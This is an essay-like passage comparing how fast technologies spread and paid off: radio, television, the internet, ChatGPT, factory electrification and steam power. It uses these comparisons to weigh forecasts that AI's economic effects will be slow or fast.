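A fair comparison starts each technology at a similar stage and measures its share of the population. Hannemyr starts each one when it settled into the form that the public adopted. For the telephone, this was the first exchange in New Haven that let subscribers call each other. Radio starts with the first commercial station, television with the end of wartime limits on production, and the internet with the first commercial providers. Dividing Hannemyr's counts by the US population gives these shares:

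| Technology | Start | Share of Americans after 5 years | After 10 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Telephone | 1878 | 1% | 1.5% |
| Radio | 1920 | 15% | 45% |
| Television | 1945 | 11% | 48% |
| Internet | 1989 | 2% | 28% |

Radio, television and the internet each passed 50 million American users within ten years, while the telephone took about 43 years. As a share of the population, the internet spread more slowly than radio or television. Even this comparison probably overstates how fast it spread, because Hannemyr counts everyone in a connected household as a user, and people were more likely to ignore a family computer than a family radio.

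However, the ranking depends on the starting date chosen for the internet. Counting from 1995, when commercial traffic took over from a government-run network, the internet reached about 60 percent of Americans in seven years, faster than both radio and television. Neither date is wrong, since the internet developed gradually from a research network into a consumer product.

Household counts show a similar pattern. Total Retail reports census figures for how long each technology took to reach half of American homes. Television and the internet took eight years, radio nine, the personal computer 17, cable television 39 and the telephone 70. The telephone spread much more slowly than the media that followed it, but adoption did not steadily speed up after that. The personal computer arrived decades after television and took about twice as long.

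### ChatGPT's two months

The figure for ChatGPT comes from analysts at the bank UBS, who used Similarweb's web traffic data to estimate, in a February 2023 note, that it had 100 million monthly users in January. Someone who tried it once that month counted the same as someone who used it every day. OpenAI announced 100 million weekly users in November 2023, a year after the launch. According to *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024), it reported more than 300 million weekly users by December 2024. It reported 800 million in October 2025.

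These are also worldwide figures. In early 2023, 100 million people were a little over 1 percent of the world's population, whereas 50 million radio listeners in 1930 would have been about 40 percent of Americans. Other online services are a better comparison. Press reports at the time said that TikTok had taken about nine months to reach 100 million users and Instagram two and a half years, so ChatGPT grew exceptionally fast even for a product that people could use on devices they already owned.

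The telephone had no such advantage, because somebody had to run a wire to every subscriber. In 1885 a company affiliated with Bell announced that it would close its 200-mile section of the line between Boston and New York, which worked well but did not cover its costs. In 2022 almost 97 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 lived in a household with internet access. By the time the two-month count began, companies and customers had spent decades paying for the computers, phones and cables that ChatGPT needed.

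Future AI software can use the same network, so there is good reason to expect it to spread quickly too. But ChatGPT's rapid adoption is not evidence that people now adopt new equipment faster than they used to, and it does little to help predict how fast robots would spread.

### How long technologies take to reach a country

Comparisons across many countries are a better test of whether diffusion has sped up. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2008) studied 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, in 166 countries. They estimated each technology's adoption lag, the time between its invention and its adoption in a given country.

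Old records often don't show when a country adopted a technology, so Comin and Hobijn estimated the date from the shape of later growth. In their model, use grows quickly at first and then more slowly, so a country where growth is still slowing sharply probably started recently. For steam and motor ships, this method puts adoption at 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. In nearly a third of cases, the method put adoption more than ten years before the technology was invented, and Comin and Hobijn discarded those results.

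The average lag was 47 years (45 in the published version, Comin and Hobijn 2010) and the median was 35. Lags were 4.3 years shorter for each decade later that a technology was invented. This trend was about equally steep before and after 1950, so it began long before digital technology.

Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended this work to 31 technologies in 139 countries for the World Intellectual Property Organization. They found an average lag of 41 years, with large differences even among recent inventions:

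| Technology | Year of invention used | Average lag in years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 |
| Passenger railways | 1825 | 78 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Passenger aviation | 1903 | 28 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

On their estimates, the adoption lag is about two thirds shorter for a technology invented a century later than another. In rich countries, which already adopted technologies early, it is only about half shorter. Adoption has sped up, but far less than the chart suggests.

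The shortest lags also exaggerate the trend. The figures for 4G count people who live within range of a signal, whether or not they use it, and mobile companies were upgrading networks they already had. Records for recent technologies also leave out late adopters. The 4G records end in 2023, 14 years after the first launch, so no recorded lag can exceed 14 years. Comin and Hobijn's internet records ended in 2003, and they required more than ten years of data, which excluded countries that adopted the internet after about 1993.

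This bias can't explain the whole trend, because lags were already falling between railways and aviation, and both technologies had many decades to reach late adopters. But it makes the rapid fall since 1990 doubtful. Some starting dates are also questionable. The 37 years for electric cars are counted from a 1973 General Motors prototype, although people were driving electric cars in the 1890s.

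A technology can also arrive in a country long before most people there use it. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri found that over two centuries poor countries caught up with rich ones in how soon they adopted technologies but fell further behind in how much they used them. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing countries use a typical technology about half as intensively as rich ones.

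### Generative AI, computers and the internet

The best comparison between AI and earlier technologies in a single country comes from a US survey of people aged 18 to 64 by Bick, Blandin and Deming. They modelled their questions on a government survey that began asking workers about computers in 1984. They start the personal computer with the IBM PC in 1981, the internet with its opening to commercial traffic in 1995, and generative AI with ChatGPT in 2022. (They chose these dates partly by asking ChatGPT.)

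The 2026 edition of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* reports that 45 percent of respondents used generative AI in late 2024, two years after the date it uses as the technology's start. The personal computer had reached about 20 percent after three years, and the internet had reached about 20 percent after two. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, which continues the series, shows AI use at 62 percent in the second quarter of 2026. AI therefore took about three and a half years to reach a level that took the internet about seven.

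AI's lead over the personal computer is much smaller at work than outside it. In an October 2025 revision, Bick and colleagues still described AI as spreading through workplaces as fast as the personal computer had, but the 2026 edition calls it faster. According to Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), 33 percent of workers used AI for their jobs in August 2024, and 25 percent used computers for theirs in 1984. An earlier edition reported that 34 percent of people used AI outside work after two years, compared with 5 percent who used a computer at home after three. Home computers were expensive, but anyone with an internet connection could try ChatGPT for free.

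These results also depend on the starting dates. Dating the personal computer from 1977, when Apple, Commodore and Tandy released popular models, would make its adoption look even slower. Dating generative AI from GPT-3 in 2020 would mean it took four years instead of two to reach the same level of adoption, which would remove most of its lead over the internet.

### From trying AI to working with it

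The share of people who use AI does not show how much they use it. By the second quarter of 2026, the same survey gave very different answers depending on the question:

| Measure | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Adults aged 18 to 64 who use generative AI for anything | 62% |
| Workers who use it for their job | 45% |
| Workers who used it for work in the past week | 39% |
| Work hours that people spent using it | 6.3% |
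| Work hours that it saved | 2.2% |

The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives the last three figures and warns that the time savings are approximate because they are workers' own estimates. Between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the share of workers who had used AI in the past week rose by about two fifths, while the share of work hours in which they used it rose by about half, from 4.1 percent. But the survey measures people's working time, so it can miss work that an AI agent does while nobody is at the keyboard.

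Surveys of AI use at work also give confusingly different figures. TechInformed compares three American estimates from around the end of 2025. About 18 percent of firms used AI, about 41 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs, and 78 percent of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. All three could be correct, since large firms employ many people and workers often use AI without an official company project.

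Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, asked nearly 14,000 workers which of the ten most important tasks in their occupation they did, and which of those they did with AI. They call current use "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but no task is done with AI by more than 70 percent of the people who do it.

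Some of the gaps have little to do with what AI can do. Only 17 percent of medical secretaries and administrative assistants use AI, although a common measure based on its abilities predicts 61 percent. The researchers suspect that privacy rules and the cost of errors limit such uses. They also found that people who had used AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks, so use may deepen as workers gain experience.

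### Adoption outside and inside AI laboratories

Narayanan and Kapoor's case for slow change depends on how AI spreads through the economy. The surveys show that most American adults already use AI, which is evidence against any version of the case in which most people take decades to start. The results are more consistent with the view that changing how people work takes longer.

With so short a record, it is hard to predict how much longer this will take. The share of work hours in which people use AI will reach half in about eight years if it keeps growing by the same percentage each year, or in about 35 years if it keeps rising by the same number of percentage points. The first pace would be quick compared with factory electrification, and the second would be about as slow.

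AI's effect on output so far is small compared with the growth of about 19 percent a year in Christiano's test. Even if workers had used all the time they saved to produce more, AI would have added only about 2 percent in total since 2022.

Yudkowsky's argument that delays could hide AI's progress until a very powerful system appears also depends on adoption, and the evidence for this argument is mixed. Regulators have not kept AI away from the public, so a powerful system would not arrive in a world unfamiliar with AI. But shallow use can leave economic output near its usual trend while AI systems improve quickly, as Yudkowsky expected.

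Arguments about AI improving AI depend on far less adoption. Suppose a few leading laboratories employ 20,000 people between them. If all 20,000 went from never using AI to using it all day, the share of American workers who use it would rise by about a hundredth of a percentage point. National surveys would not detect the change, even if it doubled the speed of AI research.

The survey shows that people in related jobs use AI more than everyone else. Computer and information research scientists have the highest rate of any occupation Equitable Growth lists, at 87 percent. That figure is the share who use AI, not the share of the research that AI does. METR's estimate of how quickly Anthropic's models are improving is much better evidence of the latter.

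Slow adoption by hospitals or law firms would therefore do little to stop a feedback loop inside a laboratory. It could still slow the loop indirectly, because customers help pay for the computing power that research needs. More computing power also requires new chips, data centres and electricity, so laboratories may have to wait for new equipment even though their software can reach users at once.

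## Factory statistics: did electricity take forty years to pay off?

Surveys of AI use at work go back only a few years, so people who expect AI to change the economy slowly often cite an older technology with a complete record. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) predicts that AI's transformative effects will take decades, because new methods, useful applications and wide adoption each come at their own pace. It draws heavily on the history of factory electricity, claiming that electricity took forty years to raise productivity because owners first had to redesign their factories around it. In slides for a World Bank talk, Narayanan uses the same example to argue that a technology can't spread until organisations and business models change.

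### David's dynamo

The story comes from "The Dynamo and the Computer," a 1990 paper by the economic historian Paul David. Three years earlier, the economist Robert Solow had joked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." David answered that the dynamo, or electricity generator, had once looked just as disappointing. In 1899, about two decades after the first light bulbs, only 3 percent of homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove machinery in American factories. The motors' share took about two more decades to reach half. Manufacturing productivity then grew by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929.

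These figures hold up. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, gives the shares and productivity indexes behind this table:

| Year | Electric motors' share of factory drive | Output per hour of work (1899 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1899 = 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1899 | under 5% | 100 | 100 |
| 1909 | just under 25% | 114 | 85 |
| 1919 | 53% | 128 | 70 |
| 1929 | 78% | 220 | 107 |

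Output per hour rose 28 percent in the twenty years to 1919 and 72 percent in the next ten. Growth in total factor productivity increased even more sharply. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, estimate that it grew 0.2 percent a year in manufacturing from 1909 to 1919 and 5.3 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries, so a few fast-growing industries cannot explain the increase.

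But the statistics describe factories, and the rest of the economy changed much less. Across all private business, total factor productivity rose 22 percent in the 1920s, or about 2 percent a year. Electricity had also been useful long before 1919 in ways these figures don't measure. For example, electric lamps were safer than gas lamps, and electric trams had replaced horse-drawn ones.

### From one shaft to a motor on every machine

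In a typical factory of the 1880s, a single steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling of every floor. Leather belts carried the motion from these line shafts to the machines. The shafts turned from morning to night even if only one machine was in use, and a breakdown could stop work in the whole building. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of where the work needed to go next.

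Many owners began by replacing the steam engine with an electric motor and changing nothing else. In a textile mill at Taftville, Connecticut, one such motor drove 1,200 looms. This swap could not save much, because fuel was only about 0.5 to 3 percent of a product's cost. Even a 25 percent cut in coal use would have lowered total costs by less than 1 percent.

From the 1890s, some factories used group drive, in which each motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines. A department could run on its own at night and no longer had to line up with the main shaft. The Keating Wheel Company built a factory in 1897 with workshops in six separate wings, which would have been awkward to power with belts. Owners could also close the holes in floors and walls that belts had run through. Fires had spread through these holes, so many owners paid less for fire insurance once they were closed.

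Unit drive gave each machine its own motor. This required five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to be powerful enough for the heaviest load on its machine. But roofs no longer had to support shafts and pulleys, so buildings could be lighter and cheaper. Owners could spread production over a single storey and arrange the machines in the order of the work. With the space overhead clear, they could install cranes and skylights, and they could add a new wing without stopping production in the old one.

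In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports from manufacturers who had switched to electric drive and found that output often rose by 20 or 30 percent or more with the same floor space, machines and workers. The head of a locomotive works said he would have installed motors even if they had used several times as much power as shafts. These were enthusiasts speaking at engineers' meetings, and Crocker had co-founded a company that sold electric motors, so the typical gain was probably smaller.

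Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the mechanism, since most of the benefit came from reorganising the work. But engineers were publicly describing that benefit 18 years before the surge began, so ignorance of it cannot explain the whole delay.

### Expensive power and old buildings

David and Wright attribute the slow start largely to existing factories that were still usable. A steam-powered mill with years of life left was not worth replacing, and an owner who added motors to it got few of the advantages of a new layout. According to Devine, electric utilities had more success with firms constructing new buildings.

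Electricity was also expensive or unavailable in many places. In 1909, 64 percent of the motor capacity in factories ran on electricity that the factories generated themselves, so a typical owner who wanted motors also had to pay for a generator. Steam turbines, longer transmission lines and mergers between small utilities then made power from utilities cheaper. David and Wright find that electrification gained momentum only after 1914 to 1917, when utilities' inflation-adjusted prices fell substantially. By 1919, factories bought the power for 57 percent of their motor capacity.

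The equipment took time to develop as well. The alternating-current motor, which was simpler and cheaper than earlier types, went on sale in 1892, but operators could not easily vary its speed. Toolmakers had designed their machines for belts, and by 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 percent of their models to unit drive.

These causes overlapped, so it is hard to say how many of the forty years each accounts for. Britain provides a rough test because cheap power came later there. It built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the 1930s its factories were about as electrified as American ones. Japan, which borrowed the technology from abroad, had more electrified factories than the United States by 1930. Both countries could copy methods that American firms had worked out by trial and error.

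Reorganising factories took the pioneers a long time, but later adopters could do it much faster once power was cheap and they had a working model to copy. A large part of the American delay probably came from building the power system and inventing the modern factory, both of which had to happen only once.

### Plants and counties that electrified early

Quick gains at individual factories can be hard to see in national statistics. Suppose a factory produces 25 percent more as soon as it electrifies, but only 2 percent of factories electrify each year. Total output then grows by an extra half a percent a year, which is easy to miss.

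*Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) found that electricity brought "rapid and long-lasting" gains in output per worker, and notes that this contradicts the usual story of a long delay. The paper compares industries across American counties from 1890 to 1940. If electricity raised productivity, the gains should be largest in industries that had used a lot of energy before electrification and were in counties close to early hydroelectric plants. Comparing places and industries in this way avoids mistaking the effects of good management for those of electricity, since well-run firms may buy new equipment first and would have done well anyway.

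*Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) uses records of individual manufacturers in North Carolina from 1905 to 1926. Damron reports that those that electrified increased their productivity and output compared with those that did not, and that average wages also rose, although the overall effect on workers was mixed.

These results are evidence against the claim that factories gained little from electricity until they were rebuilt much later. The national effect could still have been slow, because most factories did not yet have motors. The county study measures output per worker, and part of that gain came from extra equipment, because firms that electrified soon bought more capital. Total factor productivity may have risen less.

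### What else changed in the 1920s

The spread of electric motors does not by itself explain the productivity surge of the 1920s. Motors' share of factory drive rose by about 28 percentage points between 1909 and 1919, when total factor productivity hardly grew, and by about 25 points in the next decade, when it grew rapidly. David's explanation is that the later motors went into new buildings and onto individual machines. That is plausible, but nobody collected figures on how many factories used unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor. Devine infers from textbooks and engineers' debates that unit drive became the most common system only after the First World War.

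Even a complete switch to unit drive would probably leave much of the surge unexplained. Total factor productivity in manufacturing rose 76 percent over the decade, according to the estimates that David and Wright use. If every American factory had gained 30 percent from new electric drive in that time, more than half of the rise would still have come from something else.

David and Wright give several reasons besides electricity for the rise in American factory productivity in the 1920s. More than a million European immigrants arrived each year in the decade before 1914, but the war and then new laws cut the flow. Real hourly wages in industry were 50 to 70 percent higher after 1920 than ten years earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and workers changed jobs less often. Henry Ford also openly shared his methods of mass production, which other firms copied throughout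 the 1920s. Electric power suited these methods well, so its effects are hard to separate from the effects of mass production.

The capital needed per unit of output fell in all but two of 17 industry groups during the 1920s, after rising in most of them before. It generally fell further in industries that had electrified more, which is some direct evidence that electricity contributed. The First World War may also have delayed new factories, so that two decades of progress happened in one.

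Other countries had a different experience. David and Wright give these growth rates for total factor productivity in manufacturing:

| Country | Earlier | Faster period | Later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 0.2% a year (1909–19) | 5.3% (1919–29) | just under 2% (1929–37) |
| Japan | 2.2% a year (1908–20) | 4.3% (1920–30) | 2.2% (1930–38) |
| Britain | 0.6% a year (1873–1913) | 1.9% (1924–37) | |

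Productivity growth sped up in the United States, Britain and Japan, but only the American rate went from almost nothing to more than 5 percent. Wages cannot explain why Britain did worse, since industrial wages there rose as fast as American ones between 1913 and 1924. David and Wright suggest that American firms had more experience of coping with expensive labour, and that American high schools supplied workers who could easily learn new routines. The Japanese figures are uncertain, because an older set of estimates shows productivity growing more slowly in the 1920s than in the years just before and after.

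Ristuccia and Solomou (2014), in *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?*, compiled data on electricity use in manufacturing for the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan. They found no general boost to productivity from electrification; the gains varied widely between countries and industries. They concluded that the theory of general purpose technologies has limited power to predict growth.

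The American plant and county studies show that electricity helped many firms, but the American pattern of a long wait followed by a surge was not a general rule. The lack of a general rule weakens any forecast that AI must take about forty years to pay off, and any promise that a large payoff will eventually come.

### When the clock starts

The forty years also depend on what the storyteller counts from. If the payoff began in 1919, the same history gives very different delays:

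| Starting point | Date | Years until 1919 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invention of the dynamo, as DeLong dates it | 1870s | 40 to 49 |
| Edison begins selling electric power | 1882 | 37 |
| Invention of the alternating-current motor | 1888 | 31 |
| That motor goes on sale | 1892 | 27 |
| Crocker's report on gains in output | 1901 | 18 |
| Utility power becomes cheap | 1914–17 | 2 to 5 |

Economists who retell the story cite different time spans. DeLong, in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, says factories needed nearly half a century after the dynamo. According to Axios' *There is no productivity crisis, experts say* (2018), the economist Chad Syverson counts three decades from the first working alternating-current motor to 1919, when at least half of American factories still had no electricity. The 1919 figure most likely refers to factory power, of which motors supplied just over half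 that year. Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn’t Technology Sped Up Productivity?*, about work by Syverson and two colleagues, mentions a 25-year period for electricity and nearly 50 years for steam.

The shortest delay is as misleading as the longest because it leaves out earlier work. Power became cheap in 1914 only because utilities had spent three decades developing it, and by then factory engineers had been experimenting with layouts for twenty years.

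Applying a forty-year wait to AI gives very different forecasts depending on the starting point. The wait would have ended in 1996 if it began with the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, but would end in 2052 if it began with AlexNet, or in 2062 if it began with ChatGPT. Nothing in the history of electricity shows which of these events corresponds to Edison's power station.

David himself did not think the comparison could be used in this way. David and Wright found that the computer's share of business equipment was growing in the late twentieth century almost exactly as fast as factory motors had spread between 1899 and 1914, but they warned that this was probably a coincidence. They thought the history of the dynamo could show that it is too early to be disappointed with a new technology, but not whether or when a surge will come, because that depends on decisions people have not yet made.

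The comparison worked well for computers when used in that modest way. American productivity growth sped up in the late 1990s, a few years after David's paper, but slowed again in the mid-2000s.

### Does AI have line shafts?

One objection to the analogy is that AI might avoid much of electricity's delay. Old factories and costly power caused much of that delay, but AI runs on computers and networks that its users already have.

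In a later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reply that making a technology available is different from getting people to use it well. They accept that instant access removes one obstacle, but think it has only "probably made diffusion slightly faster". Users still have to change their habits, and firms and governments their structures and rules. American air traffic control, for example, still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

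The essay's main evidence about AI is that fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used its "thinking" models on any given day, nearly a year after the models came out. But it also reports that use rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5, which switched to such a model automatically. In that case, a change to the product quickly removed much of the barrier. "Slightly" also seems too low if the history of electricity is any guide, since British factories caught up within about a decade of getting a national grid.

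AI might also do some of the reorganising itself, whereas a motor could not draw a new floor plan. An AI agent can write the software that a new way of working needs, and may be able to help design the procedures too. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how people moved on to work that needed brains when machines replaced muscle power, and raises the related worry of what would be left for them if machines took over that work as well.

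The electric utilities knew that customers needed this kind of help. From 1905 the Detroit Edison Company lent motors to manufacturers and sent engineers to install them for free, because a factory did not become more productive just by switching to electricity. AI companies now offer similar help. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that OpenAI sends engineers to work with customers such as John Deere, the farm machinery maker. If AI could do most of those engineers' work, one cause of delay would shrink greatly.

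But Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many of the limits lie outside the technology, so a more capable system can't remove them. Earlier technologies have already sped up the easy parts of many jobs, and the parts that are still slow often depend on regulators or other people. If paperwork takes up a tenth of the time needed to approve a medicine, an AI that does it instantly shortens the wait by only a tenth. In law, both sides may use AI to write longer arguments, with little benefit to anyone.

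This reply is convincing for hospitals, courts and other regulated fields, but less so for industries that new firms can enter easily. In the 1920s the most productive factories were often new ones, and a new company can likewise organise itself around AI from the start. Its older competitors then have to adapt faster than they would like, or lose customers.

AI also changes faster than electric motors did, which could delay its payoff or bring it forward. A motor in 1929 did much the same job as one in 1899, so what an owner learned about it stayed useful, whereas AI systems change greatly within a year or two. Some firms may put off reorganising because they expect a better system soon, while others may find that the better system needs less reorganisation.

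### The electrical companies went first

Makers of electrical equipment adopted electric drive earlier than other manufacturers. By early 1892, General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors driving about a mile of shafts, according to Devine. It was probably the first large factory to use group drive. Seven years later, motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the drive in American factories.

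AI laboratories are likewise ahead of most of their customers. The two cases differ, though, because AI already helps with AI research, while motors helped General Electric make motors but not invent better ones. Economists sometimes call a tool that makes research more productive, such as the microscope, an "invention of a method of invention". Factory statistics from the 1920s contain no information about how fast a technology can improve when it helps develop itself.

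Narayanan and Kapoor make the same distinction between capability and impact. They expect impacts to be gradual "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly", and they told readers that neither a disappointing model nor a new breakthrough should count as evidence about their thesis. Anyone who cites factory electrification to argue that AI research will be slow is therefore making an argument that the story's best-known advocates do not make.

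Narayanan and Kapoor argue separately that self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because the obstacles to building and using powerful AI are mostly outside the systems themselves. They also wrote in 2025 that researchers were nowhere close to AI that could repeatedly improve itself, but conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis would more likely be wrong if anyone achieved it. People still direct AI research, so this has not happened yet, but the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic suggests that it is much closer than Narayanan and Kapoor expected.

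## Long-run output estimates: steam power and the Industrial Revolution

People draw opposite lessons about AI from the Industrial Revolution. In one story, James Watt improved the steam engine in 1769 and economic growth suddenly sped up. In the other, even the greatest economic change in history took many decades, so nobody should expect AI to transform the economy much faster. Economists can check both stories only with estimates of output from long before governments measured it. These estimates are fairly good for Britain from about 1760, but close to guesswork for the whole world before 1500.

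### How much one technology adds to growth

Growth accounting divides economic growth among its sources. A technology contributes when people use more of it and when it becomes cheaper to make or run. Economists weight the extra use by the technology's share of national income, assuming that a machine earns roughly what it adds to output. They weight the fall in cost by the technology's share of total output.

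If a type of machine earns 2 percent of national income and the number of machines per worker grows by 10 percent a year, the extra machines add 0.2 percentage points (2 percent of 10 percent) to yearly growth in output per worker. If making the machines accounts for 1 percent of output and their makers become 5 percent more productive each year, that adds another 0.05 points, for a total of 0.25. So a technology that is still a small part of the economy can't add much to growth, however good it is.

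Steam was a very small part of the British economy for a long time. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, found that steam power per worker grew by 4.3 percent a year between 1760 and 1800. But engines earned only about 0.1 percent of national income, so their extra use added just 0.004 points a year. Crafts, an economic historian, gives these figures for the spread and cost of steam power:

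| Year | Steam horsepower | Water horsepower | Yearly cost of one steam horsepower |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 | £33.50 |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 | £20.40 |
| 1830 | 160,000 | 160,000 | £20.40 |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 | £8.00 |
| 1907 | 9,659,000 | 178,000 | £4.00 (in 1910) |

Steam power did not match water power until 1830, 61 years after Watt's patent. Watt's engines worked at low pressure and burned about 12.5 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, compared with 30 for the older Newcomen engines. (Crafts gives these figures per year, which must be a slip.) High-pressure engines cut this to 5 pounds by the mid-nineteenth century, but they needed much better boilers, which textile mills could not get at a worthwhile price until the 1840s. Even in 1870, almost half of all steam power was in mining and cotton.

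Steam engines and railways together added about 0.01 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker from 1760 to 1800, and 0.02 from 1800 to 1830. The contribution rose to 0.20 points from 1830 to 1850 and 0.38 from 1850 to 1870, mostly because of railways, and fell to 0.21 from 1870 to 1910. Steam's largest contribution came 80 to 100 years after Watt's patent, so his engine did not set off sudden growth.

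Growth accounting counts all the income steam engines produced, even if their owners would otherwise have put the money into water wheels that worked nearly as well. Another method estimates how much more the same work would have cost without the invention. *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts 2002) reports that the historian Nick von Tunzelmann used this second method to estimate that British national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1 percent lower without Watt's engine. Neither method shows much effect before 1830.

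### Steam, electricity and computers

Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, applied the same accounting to three technologies, each in the leading economy of its time:

| Technology | Period | Points added to yearly growth | Share of growth in output per person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.01 | 4% |
| | 1800–30 | 0.01 | 2% |
| | 1830–60 | 0.26 | 24% |
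| Electricity, United States | 1899–1929 | 0.56 | 28% |
| | 1919–29 alone | 0.98 | 47% |
| Computers and communications, United States | 1974–90 | 0.69 | 30% |
| | 1991–95 | 0.79 | 55% |
| | 1996–2000 | 1.86 | 56% |

Computers were already adding more to growth in the 1970s and 1980s than steam did at its peak. Solow joked during this period that computers were missing from the productivity statistics, and Crafts concluded that the real puzzle was why economists had expected so much from them so soon.

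Computers' lead is smaller than it looks, because American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality and nobody has done this for steam engines or electric motors. The adjustment counts a faster machine at the same price as more computing equipment. Without it, computers would have added about 0.5 points in 1974–90, close to electricity's 0.56.

Spillovers, the gains a technology makes possible in other industries, are a bigger problem for the comparison. Electricity's figure for the 1920s includes 0.7 points for the reorganisation of factories and would be about 0.3 without them, whereas steam's figures include no spillovers. The most generous allowance that Crafts considers would credit steam with all the productivity growth in cotton, wool and iron from 1780 to 1860. This would add 0.22 points a year and bring steam's figure for 1830–60 to 0.48, almost level with the unadjusted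 figure for computers. But the allowance makes little sense before 1830, because inventors designed the famous textile machines for other sources of power.

Computers also made a difference sooner than steam did, though the wait depends on the starting date. These figures begin more than twenty years after companies started selling computers in the early 1950s. Steam took about 80 years from Watt's patent, or nearly 140 from Newcomen's engine of 1712.

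In *A New Industrial Revolution?*, Kishtainy (2025) cites Crafts to argue that AI's full effect on the economy will take time, though probably less than earlier technologies took. Three cases are too few to establish that the delays are getting shorter. The accounting is more useful for showing what would have to happen for AI to have a large effect quickly.

Steam power grew so slowly that stationary engines' share of national income took more than a century to rise from 0.1 to 2.2 percent. The stock of computer hardware grew much faster, by 17 to 36 percent a year, but its share of income rose only from 1.0 to 1.8 percent between 1974–90 and 1996–2000, because computers kept getting cheaper. If AI's share stays small for the same reason, AI will add only modestly to growth even if its use grows very fast. But if AI can do most of the work that people do, its share could be large and rising,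 and it would add far more to growth than steam or computers did.

### When British growth began

The story of a sudden take-off once had good statistical support. In 1981 the economic historian Charles Feinstein estimated that British total factor productivity grew by 0.2 percent a year before 1800 and 1.3 percent from 1800 to 1830. During the 1980s Crafts and Knick Harley lowered the estimates of growth in this period. Cotton and iron had improved greatly, but much of the economy, including most services, had hardly improved. On Crafts's later figures, productivity did not grow from 1760 to 1780, then grew by 0.3 percent a year until 1831 and 0.75 percent until 1873.

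Lower estimates of growth during the Industrial Revolution imply that Britain was already richer in the mid-18th century than historians had thought, so some growth must have happened earlier. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) uses data on English wages and population since 1250 to look for when it started.

Before industrialization, most people worked the land, and the amount of land was fixed. When the population grew, each worker had less land and earned less, unless productivity rose too. Plague halved England's population between 1300 and 1450, and real wages rose steeply. The population then recovered and wages fell. By 1630 both were almost exactly at their 1300 levels, so productivity had hardly changed in more than three centuries. After that, wages were higher than the earlier relationship between population and wages would predict.

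From this, Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity did not grow before 1600, then grew by about 2 percent a decade until 1800 and 5 percent a decade from 1810 to 1860. Growth therefore began more than 150 years before Watt's patent. This starting date is fairly secure, because they let the first change fall anywhere between 1550 and 1800, and several versions of their model strongly favoured 1600. But they fixed the second change at 1810 in advance, so they estimated its size without testing its date.

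Even the size is uncertain. The 95 percent ranges for the two periods, 1 to 4 percent and 3 to 8 percent a decade, overlap. The estimates also changed a great deal between drafts:

| Estimate | Yearly growth in productivity |
| --- | --- |
| Feinstein, 1981 | 0.2% before 1800, 1.3% in 1800–30 |
| Crafts, 1995 | 0% in 1760–80, 0.3% in 1780–1831, 0.75% in 1831–73 |
| Bouscasse and colleagues, 2021 draft | 0% before 1600, 0.4% in 1600–1810, 1.7% after 1810 |
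| Bouscasse and colleagues, final version | 0% before 1600, 0.2% in 1600–1800, 0.5% in 1810–60 |

The 2021 abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021), described a rapid acceleration in growth at the Industrial Revolution. The March 2023 draft gave growth rates of 3 percent a decade before the acceleration and 6 percent after it.

The large difference comes from how the researchers treat land. England's population grew very fast after 1760, yet wages rose. If land was still as important in production as in 1300, only a big jump in productivity could explain this, and the model estimates productivity growth of 16 percent a decade. The final version lets land become less important, because coal replaced firewood and the food that people and animals need for muscle power. Land's weight in production then falls by about half between 1760 and 1860, so much less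 productivity growth is needed to explain the rise in population and wages.

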